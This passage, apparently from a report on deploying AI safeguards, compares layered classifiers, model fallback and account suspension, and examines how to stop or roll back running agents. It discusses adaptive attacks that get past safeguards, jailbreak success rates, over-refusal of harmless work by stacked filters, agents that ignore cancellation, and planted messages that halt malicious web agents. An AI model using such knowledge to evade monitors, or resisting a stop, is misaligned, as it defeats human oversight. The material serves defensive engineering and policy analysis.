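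The result changes a great deal if the checks share even some of their blind spots. Suppose a fifth of each check's misses are requests that all three miss, and the rest are independent:

joint miss rate ≈ 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08<sup>3</sup> = 0.02 + 0.0005 ≈ 2.05%

That is about twenty times the rate for independent checks. A fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce it only to about 2.004 percent.

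Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication argument simplistic because some cases are just hard, and every component may fail on them together. They also argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish independence, although testing can justify modest confidence. Even to show with 95 percent confidence that three checks together miss no more than 0.1 percent of harmful requests, a provider would need to test about 3,000 representative ones and have none get past all three. Attackers would then look for harmful requests unlike the ones tested.

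Yang's experiment measured the overlap directly. Besides the text patterns, it used language models to read each proposed action and decide whether to block it.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

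Yang converts such results into the number of independent checks that would do equally well:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)

The two language models in the table are worth 1.3 checks, and the patterns combined with one model are worth 2.1. By the same formula, the three overlapping checks in the calculation above are worth 1.7. Using models from different companies helped little, since pairs that included a DeepSeek model were worth only 1.3 to 1.4 checks.

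A check's accuracy on its own was also a poor predictor of how much it added to the stack. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern set's miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that the language models had all missed.

The patterns and the model jointly missed only seven actions, too few to prove that their misses are independent. Nobody tried to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write a command that matches none of them. The figures in the table count a request for human review as a catch. For one of the other models, the miss rate was 1.4 percent when counted this way and 9.8 percent if nobody was available to do the review.

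The experiment also had the problem described in the previous section. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name in the response. A company that rents a model as a classifier should record that name too.

Anthropic's results are broadly similar. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that the probe and classifier worked better together. Adding a different kind of detector seems to help more than adding another of the same kind. This may become more important, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which models' errors became more correlated as they became more capable.

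But using a different mechanism doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will withstand an attack aimed at it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on two small open-weight models, using automated attacks that adapted to each safeguard. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, and much of this overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered whatever the safeguard. One probe scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one 93 percent of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts that the attack had adapted to it. Anthropic considers probes harder to fool than a model's output. That may be true of its own probe, which uses every layer of the model and which outsiders cannot inspect, but it isn't true of probes in general.

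The miss rate also varied with the attack. The best safeguard, a separate classifier, let through 3 percent of one kind of attack and 19 percent of another kind, which had a thirtieth of the computing budget. Customers therefore shouldn't expect a provider's miss rate to hold for attacks that weren't in its test.

Layers can still be worth adding when they overlap. Sharma and colleagues found that a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14 percent of a sample of prompts from their prototype's test. An input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent.

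Combining checks causes more false alarms. Three parallel checks that each flag 0.1 percent of harmless requests could together flag up to 0.3 percent. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the full stack of safeguards refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts, many of which resembled harmful ones. The rate predicted from measurements of the individual safeguards was 60 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend statistical layers for the more modest purpose of reducing how often the final safeguard has to act. They give the example of a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a conventionally engineered shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. The second system doesn't have to be perfect, because its job is to make emergency shutdowns rare. For tool calls, the backup company's permission check is the equivalent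 of the shutdown system. The text in the "answer" field has no equivalent, and the last check on it is another classifier.

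## Refusing, suspending access or falling back to a weaker model

When a classifier flags the customer's question about version 4.2, the endpoint can decline it, cut off an answer it has already begun, pass the question to another model, or suspend the customer or the whole company. In the earlier example, where attacks were rare, about ten out of eleven flagged requests were harmless. When a provider chooses between these responses, it therefore matters a good deal how much each one disrupts harmless callers.

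| Response | What it prevents | What a harmless caller loses |
|---|---|---|
| Decline before output | Any answer to this request | The whole answer |
| Cut the stream | The rest of the answer | The answer, after time spent reading part of it |
| Retry on another model | An answer from the stronger model | Some speed and quality |
| Suspend a user or organisation | Further attempts from the same account | Answers to every question, possibly for days |

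Refusing before any output gives the most protection against a single dangerous answer, because nobody receives any of it. But the endpoint has to decide without seeing what the model would write. Cutting the stream partway lets the endpoint check the answer too, but the customer may already have read the harmful part. Half an answer can also leave a harmless customer worse off than no answer. For example, if the assistant tells her to uninstall version 4.2 of her backup software and the stream stops before the instructions for installing 4.3, her computers are no longer being backed up.

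After a refusal, an attacker can reword the request and try again, but after a suspension they first need another account. The people OpenAI paid to attack its classifier needed 229 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. An attacker whose account is suspended after a few dozen flags may never find one.

### Anthropic's fallback, step by step

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with deliberately cautious classifiers. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that the company tuned the classifiers for robustness first, knowing they would flag some harmless technical work. Anthropic could release the new model's other abilities sooner because it sent flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Much of the burden of this decision fell on biologists and security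 engineers doing harmless work.

The backup company has to ask for the fallback in every request, by setting a parameter called fallbacks. The process that Anthropic documents goes like this:

1. Trigger. A classifier flags the customer's question. Nothing else starts a fallback, so if Fable 5 is overloaded or its server fails, the company's program simply gets the error.
2. Choice of model. If the company has set fallbacks to "default", Anthropic chooses the next model according to the category of the refusal. The company can instead name up to three models from a permitted list, and the endpoint tries them in order. Some categories have no recommended model, and under the default setting the refusal then stands.
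3. Handoff. The second model answers, and the endpoint puts a marker where its output begins:

```
{
  "trigger": { "category": "cyber", "type": "refusal" },
  "to": { "model": "claude-opus-4-8" },
  "from": { "model": "claude-fable-5" },
  "type": "fallback"
}
```

4. Flags in mid-answer. If the endpoint is streaming, it keeps the text that the customer has already received, inserts the marker, and has the second model continue from there. If it is not streaming, it drops the unfinished text and the second model starts afresh.
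5. Later turns. For about an hour, the endpoint sends the rest of the conversation straight to the second model. These answers carry no marker, because no model declined anything in that turn. The program can still recognise them from the model name and the record of attempts.
6. Return to a refusal. If the second model is overloaded, or the company has used up its rate limit for that model, the endpoint returns the original refusal and names a model that the program could try directly. If every model in the list declines, the program gets the last one's refusal.

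When a streamed answer falls back to a second model, any harmful text that Fable 5 wrote before the classifier acted stays in the answer, and the second model builds on it. Starting over is safer, but the customer then has to wait for the complete answer.

Keeping a conversation on the second model also affects harmless questions. If the customer next asks how to restore a folder, Opus 4.8 will probably answer that too. Bricken and colleagues explain that Fable 5's classifiers would probably flag the new request as well, because the flagged question remains in the conversation.

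The last step means the fallback itself fails closed. Suppose news of the security flaw brings 60 flagged questions a minute, and the company's limit for Opus 4.8 is 50. Ten of the company's customers a minute then get a refusal, when the question is most urgent. Anthropic advises its API customers to set the second model's rate limit high enough for the refusals they expect.

Programmers can also forget to include the setting in some requests. For example, the button for regenerating an answer may run separate code that nobody updated. This failure is safe because it causes an unnecessary refusal rather than releasing an unchecked answer.

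Falling back to a weaker model costs little. Providers store text that a model has recently read and charge less when the model reads it again. Storing a conversation for a new model normally costs 1.25 or 2 times the ordinary price per token, depending on how long it stays stored, while reading it from storage costs a tenth of the ordinary price. Bricken and colleagues describe a credit that lowers the price of switching to Opus 4.8 to that tenth. If the provider had already stored a 100,000-token conversation for Fable 5, reading it into Opus 4.8 would cost the same as 10,000 tokens at the ordinary price, compared with at least 125,000 without the credit.

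At the launch in June, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that came before any output. It has since introduced charges for three categories of these refusals, to make large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards more expensive. The charges also apply when a harmless question is flagged, such as one from a biologist.

### OpenAI's suspensions

OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to a model if the customer's traffic looks suspicious often enough to pass certain thresholds. Requests to that model then return the "cyber_policy" error. In late November 2026, OpenAI's documentation applied this rule to API models that it classifies as High or Critical in cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

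Suppose the backup company's assistant ran on one of these models and had 2,000 customers, one of whom was an attacker. If the company sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each customer, OpenAI may suspend only the attacker, after human review and warnings. Without the identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole company, and the 1,999 harmless customers would lose the assistant too. OpenAI mentions review and warnings only for suspending single users, so the company might get no warning.

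The suspension appears to last seven days, since customers can appeal to OpenAI's support staff to get access back sooner. OpenAI doesn't promise a reply by any particular time, so an answer may not come before the suspension ends. A customer would do better to have another model ready, because OpenAI revokes access only to the models concerned.

Suspending one identifier does little to stop a determined attacker. The backup company assigns the identifiers, so an attacker who can open a new account on its help page with a new e-mail address can return the same day. If the company makes new accounts harder to get, suspensions work better, but customers with an urgent question wait longer for their first answer.

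### The rerouting of Codex users in February 2026

OpenAI has also used fallback, at first without telling the affected users. On 5 February 2026, it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate cyberattacks from start to finish, but treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity as a precaution.

It is unclear what users could have known beforehand. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which introduced a programme for verified security professionals, warned that classifiers would look for suspicious activity and that people doing security work might be affected, but the warning did not mention a change of model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), now states that OpenAI may automatically route some risky requests to GPT-5.2. An earlier copy lacks that statement, so OpenAI may have added it after the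 launch.

On the afternoon of 12 February, a paying customer noticed that Codex had become much slower and felt different from that morning. The customer switched on detailed logs and found that the model field contained gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. They posted the log on the discussion site Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The discussion includes a later report that the switch had happened again to someone who had verified their identity with OpenAI.

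OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms most of this. Classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a weaker model. The checks applied to whole accounts, so a flagged user's harmless requests could also go to GPT-5.2. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. Users could regain access by verifying their identity.

OpenAI expected the measure to affect very little traffic, but conceded that classifiers might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A software fault had apparently also flagged users who should not have been affected. OpenAI seems to have fixed it soon afterwards, though *Cyber Safety* doesn't mention it.

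The notices came after the complaints. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, reproduces a message, apparently from OpenAI, promising notices in every version of Codex. OpenAI then added one to a test version of its command-line program and said the other versions would have it within days.

Complaints continued in April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists reports from users who were flagged while reorganising user interface code or preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. These reports are one-sided and can't be used to estimate the false positive rate. The guide also quotes a banner that warned users of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses. The banner did not mention another model, so anyone who read only the banner could still have blamed GPT-5.3-Codex for GPT-5.2's mistakes.

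### Whether callers should see the switch

There is a reasonable case for switching models silently. If the API marks the switch, an attacker's program can test a thousand wordings and discard the flagged ones without reading the answers. Without a marker, the attacker has to work out whether each poor answer came from the weaker model or the stronger one, and may spend hours trying to fix an attack that doesn't work.

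But a silent switch is hard to hide from someone who looks for it. The customer in February noticed it from the speed and quality of the answers, and found the weaker model's name in the log. To hide the switch, OpenAI would have had to put a false name in the log, and callers could no longer rely on the name in any response. The statistical tests described earlier could still detect the switch. Attackers have a reason to run such tests, while most harmless users will only get worse answers.

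Those worse answers can cause harm. A programmer who asks GPT-5.3-Codex to look for security flaws may get a clean result and conclude that the code is safe, not knowing that GPT-5.2 did the search and missed something. Switching models without telling users also makes it harder for the provider to learn of mistaken flags. OpenAI relied on users to report them, which users can't do if they haven't noticed the switch.

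Telling users when they have been switched to a weaker model is the better policy if the provider also counts flags for each account. An attacker can still find out whether a wording passes, but each failed attempt adds a flag and moves the account closer to suspension. The provider can withhold the exact trigger, as it can with a refusal.

Both companies have become more open about switching models. In June, Bricken and colleagues called the retry "invisible" when a classifier stopped a streamed answer before any output, although the program could still find the retry in the record of attempts. Anthropic now adds a marker in this case too.

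### Fallback and the Simplex architecture

Engineers designed complex systems that could fall back to simpler ones long before chatbots existed. Lui Sha described one such design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, but a simple controller that engineers have verified can take over. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight controller with one based on the older 747's.

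The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover, so engineers calculate in advance a region of states from which it always can. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, a state consists of the pole's angle, the cart's position, and the speed of each. The engineers find a function V of the state, similar to energy, that keeps decreasing while the simple controller is in charge. They also find a limit c such that the pole cannot fall over and the cart cannot hit the end of its track as long as V is no greater than c. A monitor calculates V many times a second and switches to the simple controller before V exceeds c.

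Anthropic's fallback has the same structure, with Fable 5 as the complex controller, a classifier as the monitor and Opus 4.8 as the simple controller. But Opus 4.8 is another large neural network that nobody has verified, and it can also give harmful answers. Nobody can calculate which conversations it is certain to recover from. The classifier is also a less reliable monitor, because it misses some harmful requests and may act too late on others.

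A weaker model is safer mainly because it is less able to help an attacker, and the difference can be small. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 77.6 percent of a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5.2, the fallback for risky requests, solved 67.7 percent. Providers also keep replacing their models, so the fallback may soon be a model that would have needed special safeguards a year or two earlier.

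The backup company could build something much closer to Simplex. Its staff know which versions have the flaw and can put them in a table with a fixed message for each. When a classifier flags the question about version 4.2, the program looks up the version and displays "Version 4.2 has this flaw. Please install 4.3 today." Engineers can test every entry, and the message can't contain attack instructions because staff wrote it. The table covers only the questions that staff anticipated, but for this customer it would be safer and more useful than a refusal.

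### When the check itself fails

A content filter's classifier sometimes crashes or takes too long. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure service then fails open, meaning that it returns the answer unfiltered, with a status code of 200 and the usual sign that generation ended normally. The only indication of the failure is an error called "content_filter_error" in the part of the response that reports the filter's results.

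The backup company's corrected program would show such an answer to the customer, because the stop reason is normal and the text fits the format. Microsoft advises callers to look for the error. In the company's program, that takes two more lines before the answer is shown:

```
if reply.content_filter_results.error:
    pass_to_staff("nobody checked this answer")
```

The program now fails closed even though the endpoint fails open. This works only if the program waits for the complete response before displaying anything.

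OpenAI gives the opposite advice to companies whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. It advises them to check every tool call against an approved list, block unauthorised calls, hold unclear or risky ones for a person to approve, and fail closed when their own review system is unavailable. Its documentation of these safeguards doesn't state what happens when one of OpenAI's own classifiers is down.

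A rough calculation shows when each choice makes sense. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, H the average harm from a harmful request that nobody checks, and L the cost of blocking a harmless one. While the check is down, the expected costs per request are:

failing open = qH

failing closed = (1 − q)L

The endpoint should therefore fail closed when

qH > (1 − q)L, or equivalently H/L > (1 − q)/q

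If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the right-hand side is 0.9999 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,999. Failing closed is worthwhile if an unchecked harmful request costs at least 9,999 times as much as blocking a harmless one. If a blocked question costs the backup company $5 because an employee has to answer it, the company should fail closed when H is more than about $50,000. By this measure, an endpoint that filters insults should fail open, and one that could help with chemical weapons should fail closed.

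H is an average over all harmful requests, including those the model declines by itself. In Anthropic's automated tests, 86 percent of jailbreaks succeeded against a model without classifiers. If the same share of harmful requests succeeded here, the average harmful answer would have to do about $58,000 of damage for failing closed to be worthwhile ($50,000 ÷ 0.86).

The value of q also depends on who knows about the failure. An attacker may notice the error in Microsoft's response and send as many requests as possible before the filter recovers, or overload the filter on purpose. If this raises the share of harmful requests to one in 100, the ratio falls from 9,999 to 99, and the company should fail closed for any H above $495. A provider that fails open should watch for unusual traffic during the failure and be ready to switch to failing closed.

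L also varies with the urgency of the request. A customer who wants to restore a file can usually wait a minute, so holding the request until the check recovers may do much less harm than refusing it. Someone who needs advice in an emergency may not be able to wait even that long.

If the check is slow, waiting for it on every request can bring down the rest of the service. The circuit-breaker pattern prevents this. While the breaker is closed, the program sends each request to the check and counts failures. After, say, five failures in 30 seconds, the breaker opens and the program stops calling the check. A minute later, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few requests through as a test. If they succeed, it closes again, and if they fail, it opens for another minute. The names can mislead, because a closed breaker lets requests through, as in an electrical circuit, while a system that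 fails closed blocks them. Someone still has to decide whether unchecked answers go out while the breaker is open. The same pattern can protect a service from a failing model. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) automatically rerouted requests for GPT-5.3-Codex while the model's provider was returning errors, and a circuit breaker is one way to trigger such a switch.

### When falling back is better than refusing

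The same comparison applies to a request that a working classifier has flagged. Falling back adds two quantities to the calculation. D is what a harmless caller loses by getting the weaker model's answer, and r is the share of the harm the weaker model would still cause.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer with the stronger model | qH |
| Fall back | qrH + (1 − q)D |
| Refuse | (1 − q)L |

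In the earlier example, 95 of about 1,095 flagged requests were harmful, so q is now about 8.7 percent. Suppose again that a refusal costs $5, a weaker answer costs $1, and the weaker model would cause half the harm. The stronger model should answer if H is below about $21, and the weaker one should answer if H is between $21 and $84. Neither should answer if H is higher.

For other values the middle range can disappear. With a little algebra, falling back is the cheapest choice for some value of H only if

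D/L < 1 − r

The switch must remove a larger share of the harm than of the value to harmless callers. In the example, it removes half the harm and a fifth of the value, so it meets this condition.

OpenAI's launch figures give a rough estimate of how much rerouting Codex users from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 hindered attackers and ordinary programmers. GPT-5.2 solved 13 percent fewer hacking exercises. On two tests of ordinary programming work, it scored 2 percent lower (55.6, down from 56.8) and 20 percent lower (62.2, down from 77.3). Falling back was therefore defensible for work like the first test, but for work like the second it hindered harmless programmers more than attackers.

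Exercises measure harm poorly, however, and the difference may be larger in long attacks. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex, a close relative of the fallback model, below its High level because it was not consistent enough across operations. For the most severe harms, even a small r makes falling back too dangerous. This may be why Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and category, and declines some flagged requests without offering another model.

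## Stopping an agent that is already acting

An endpoint can decline a question before anyone reads the answer, but it can't undo what an agent has already done. Suppose the backup company uses an agent to move 80,000 customer accounts from an old database to a new one, in batches of 1,000. For each batch, the agent copies the accounts, switches those customers to the new database, and e-mails them a new sign-in address. It has sent 300 of the 1,000 e-mails for batch 41 when an employee notices that some of the copied accounts have the wrong expiry date.

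The obvious response is to stop the model from writing anything more. But a model only produces text, and as Perez points out, its output becomes an action only when a program carries it out. This helps the company in one way, because it can halt an ordinary program whatever the model writes. It also means that a good deal can continue after the model has stopped:

- A copying job that the agent started on the database server runs to its end, because it no longer needs the model.
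- The mail server delivers the messages it has already accepted.
- The key that the agent used to sign in to the database still works for any program that has it.
- A second agent, which deletes the backups of expired accounts, reads the wrong dates and deletes backups that customers have paid for.

### Where a stop can act

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and finds that acting at any one of them only partially halts it. The table covers the five places that matter most to a company like this one.

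| Stopping point | What ends | What can continue | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | New text and new tool calls | Tool calls already issued, and the jobs they started | The provider, or the company if it stops sending requests |
| Tool permission | New calls to that tool | Calls in progress; similar work through another tool | The company |
| Credentials | New sign-ins with the revoked key | In some systems, sessions that are already open; access through other keys | Whoever issued the key |
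| Network | Traffic to and from the agent's computer | Programs on that computer; jobs on other computers | The company or its cloud host |
| Computer | Every program on it | Agents and jobs on other computers | The company or its cloud host |

Stopping the agent at any of these points does not recall an e-mail it has already sent. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs that staff need to work out what happened, so the company should keep them on a different computer from the agent. The company also needs a list of every job and every other agent that this agent has started. It has to compile the list while the agent is running, because the information may be lost once the agent stops.

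Many systems have a cancel function, but it often only sends a request that the running program has to check for. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across clouds and devices, reports a test in which a program wrote one record at each of twelve stages and the task was cancelled after the third. In half of the 24 runs, the program checked for a cancellation before every stage, and it wrote nothing more. In the other half it didn't check, and the total number of records implies that it completed all twelve stages. Even with the check, the system could not force arbitrary code or a model request already under way to stop. A status of "cancelled" is therefore weak evidence that the work has ended, and staff should check the database for new records.

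### When other agents have used the output

The agent that deletes backups is a harder problem because it is doing its job correctly with bad data. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in a smart home. A planning agent supplied a schedule with an error, and an assistant that relied on the schedule sent wrong commands to a desk lamp. A third agent, which never read the schedule, controlled two other devices. The table shows the results, averaged over five runs, when the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

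| Response to the alarm | Faulty lamp commands | Faulty answers to users | Commands from the unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, narrower cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule had no effect because the assistant had already read it. When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking it prevented every faulty command and kept all 45 answers correct. Stopping the source is precise and takes little effort, but it works only until something uses the source's output.

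Airlock keeps a record of which agent has read what. When an alarm goes off, it follows the record forward from the faulty output and halts only the work that depends on that output. In the late case above, its quarantine did no better than stopping the planner's team, since all the assistant's answers were faulty by then. In other tests, Zhan and colleagues report that it preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that let no faulty actions through. However, every message and action must pass through Airlock's own software, and the researchers did not consider agents that adapt to evade it.

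Speed also matters. The first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the alarm. In the main tests, about 99 percent of stop commands to the busiest computer took less than about 2.3 seconds. A person who has to read an alarm, understand it and find the right button will often need longer than 7.6 seconds.

For two agents, the backup company only needs to know that the second agent reads the new database, and to stop both.

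### Three ways to stop a machine

Designers of factory machines have long had to decide how abruptly a machine should stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, without controlling how the machine comes to rest. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control, but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

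For an agent, the nearest thing to power is its ability to act, which comes from its keys, its tool permissions and its running programs. The categories then apply to the migration like this:

| Category | What the company does | Batch 41 afterwards | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Revokes the keys and ends the program and its jobs at once | 1,000 customers switched, but only 300 told | The agent is leaking or destroying data |
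| 1 | Gives the agent two minutes to finish the batch, then revokes the keys | 1,000 customers switched and told, some with wrong dates | Two more minutes will do little harm |
| 2 | Lets the agent finish the batch and pauses it, with its keys still valid | The same as for category 1 | Staff want to check something and resume soon |

The damage from a category 0 stop depends on when it comes. If it had come while the agent was copying accounts, the database could have discarded the unfinished batch by itself, provided the agent copied each batch in one transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. But a database transaction cannot undo e-mails that the agent has already sent.

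A category 1 stop requires some cooperation from the agent, so software outside the agent has to enforce a time limit in case the agent ignores the request and keeps running. A category 2 stop is convenient but leaves the most risk, because the agent still has working keys if something causes it to resume. A paused agent may also keep parts of the database locked, so customers can't use them.

Choosing between categories 0 and 1 comes down to a comparison. Let h be the harm the agent does per minute, t the number of minutes a controlled stop takes, and C the extra cost of cleaning up after an abrupt one. The controlled stop is better when

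ht < C

Suppose the agent gets 10 expiry dates wrong per minute and each costs $5 to correct, so h is $50. If finishing the batch takes two minutes, the errors will cost $100. If sorting out a half-finished batch would take $600 of staff time, the agent should finish it. If the agent is sending customers' passwords to a stranger, C would have to be enormous to justify letting it run for even a few more seconds.

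But the staff may not know which of these is happening. They have seen some wrong dates, which could be the whole problem or the first visible part of a bigger one. It therefore makes sense to design the migration so that a category 0 stop does little damage whenever it happens, for example by using small batches and recording each step before and after. The staff can then cut everything off first and investigate afterwards.

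### Undoing or completing partial work

After the stop, about half of the customers are in each database. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint and running compensating actions for the steps that have already taken effect. A compensating action offsets an earlier one without erasing it. For instance, a second e-mail can correct the first, but the customer has still read the first. The architecture treats rollback as the most demanding of its six ways to interrupt an agent, because the tools have to provide the compensating actions.

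For the migration, the recovery could go like this:

1. Contain the damage. Keep the second agent stopped, so that it deletes no more backups, and save copies of the logs and of both databases before changing anything.
2. Take stock. Mark every action as done, not done or unknown. If the connection broke while the agent was sending e-mail 301, only the mail server's records can show whether it went out.
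3. Choose a direction. Going back makes sense if most of the copied accounts are wrong, and going forward makes sense if only a few are.
4. To go back, copy any changes that customers have made in the new database to the old one, and then switch the customers back. Send a correction to the 40,300 who received the new address. Delete the copies last, because deleting them first would cut 41,000 customers off from their accounts.
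5. To go forward, correct the dates and send the remaining 700 e-mails.
6. Check that each of the 80,000 accounts is active in exactly one database. A person can then issue new keys and restart the agent.

Step 5 could easily send some customers the same e-mail twice. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends giving tool calls idempotency keys, which let the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. If every e-mail request carries a key made from the batch and customer numbers, the company can safely resend all of batch 41, and only the missing 700 e-mails will go out.

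Software can automate some of the recovery. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that records each tool call and, when something fails, looks up and runs the matching compensating action. If it can't find one, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so it fails open. If nobody had registered a compensating action for the e-mail tool, the system would skip the e-mails during recovery, and 40,300 customers would be left with the wrong address. A fail-safe version would treat an action as irreversible until someone had shown how to reverse it, and would hand the unknown cases to a person.

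It would help if tools declared beforehand whether their actions can be undone. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that these labels don't directly specify what would reverse an action, who has the authority to restore things, what compensation would cost, or how long recovery stays possible. The time limit could decide the outcome here, because if the storage service keeps deleted backups for seven days, an error that the staff notice on the eighth day is permanent.

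Nowaczyk would prevent much of this by limiting what the agent can do. In his example, an agent that manages electric vehicles can run simulations freely but can send a vehicle only reversible commands within fixed limits. If any check fails, the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and calls a person. An agent that halts before it acts leaves nothing to undo, but a database migration can't consist entirely of reversible steps.

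### What the AI Act requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Like the rules on instructions and logs, this one has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The backup company's migration would not normally count as high-risk.

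The firm that sells software for sorting job applications will have to comply. Suppose its agent has rejected 200 of 500 applicants by e-mail when someone at the employer presses the button. The remaining 300 are unharmed, but the 200 may have lost a job because of the fault that prompted the stop. The Act doesn't settle whether the system is in a safe state if it simply sends nothing more, so the firm could reasonably argue that its button satisfies the article even if nobody reviews the 200 rejections.

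As the system's provider, the firm has to build the stop button. It can end its own program and stop sending requests, but it can't stop anything running on the model company's servers. Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence, and that it gives no public authority the power to press the button. The task therefore falls to a member of the employer's staff, and people pay less attention when they monitor a process that rarely needs their intervention.

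A better rule would at least require the provider to state, for each kind of stop, what ends, what continues and what the employer has to correct. The provider knows or should know this, and could include it in the instructions for use that the Act already requires.

### When stopping does harm

An escalator's emergency stop can make people fall, and a chemical plant that shuts down too abruptly can release the substances it was meant to contain. Two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco show that stopping an AI system can cause similar problems.

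On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. The following month, Cruise told the federal road safety regulator that the car should have stayed where it was, and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

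Pulling over is normally a sensible way to stop, because a car at the edge of the road is less likely to cause another crash. In the terms of IEC 60204-1, it is a controlled stop, but here the movement meant to make the stop safe caused further injury. The car's software had misjudged the situation, so the safe state its designers had chosen was the wrong one. A fixed choice of safe state depends on the system's information about what has just happened, which may be poor after an accident. Similarly, if the agent in the migration is corrupting every record it touches, giving it two minutes to finish the batch spreads the damage.

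In the other incident, on 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and cars stood still in junctions and added to the traffic jams.

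Waiting for confirmation is careful when one car does it, but hundreds of cars waiting at the same time block the streets, possibly including those that fire engines need. Nothing had gone wrong with the individual stops, but a single event triggered them together, and they all depended on the same small group of people.

Companies that pause their agents for human approval can end up with a long queue. Suppose a fault makes 200 agents pause at once, each needs three minutes of review, and two people are on duty. They can review 40 agents an hour, so the last one waits about five hours. If the paused agents have locked parts of a database, customers wait too. The company can reduce this risk by having agents release whatever they hold before they pause. It should also rehearse stopping all of them together, since no queue would form in a test with one agent.

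### Halting someone else's agent

All the stops described so far work only if someone controls the agent's program, keys or computer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped a July 2026 intrusion by AI agents before anyone had identified OpenAI as their operator. A victim can close its own accounts and block traffic to its servers, but it can't shut down an agent that someone else runs.

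A message placed where an agent will read it might stop the agent. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested this in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful instructions, covering tasks such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. They put a message on the second page each agent visited and counted how often the agent stopped immediately after reading it, before doing any harm. They also gave an agent 250 harmless tasks to see whether the message would stop those too.

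The agents ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. Some read pages as text and others as images. The operators of some had told them in advance to ignore any message of this kind, and one model had no safety training left. The researchers tried four messages:

| Message | Malicious agents halted, average | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, a hidden text that software selected by trial and error | 47.1% | 22.0% |
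| A direct command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

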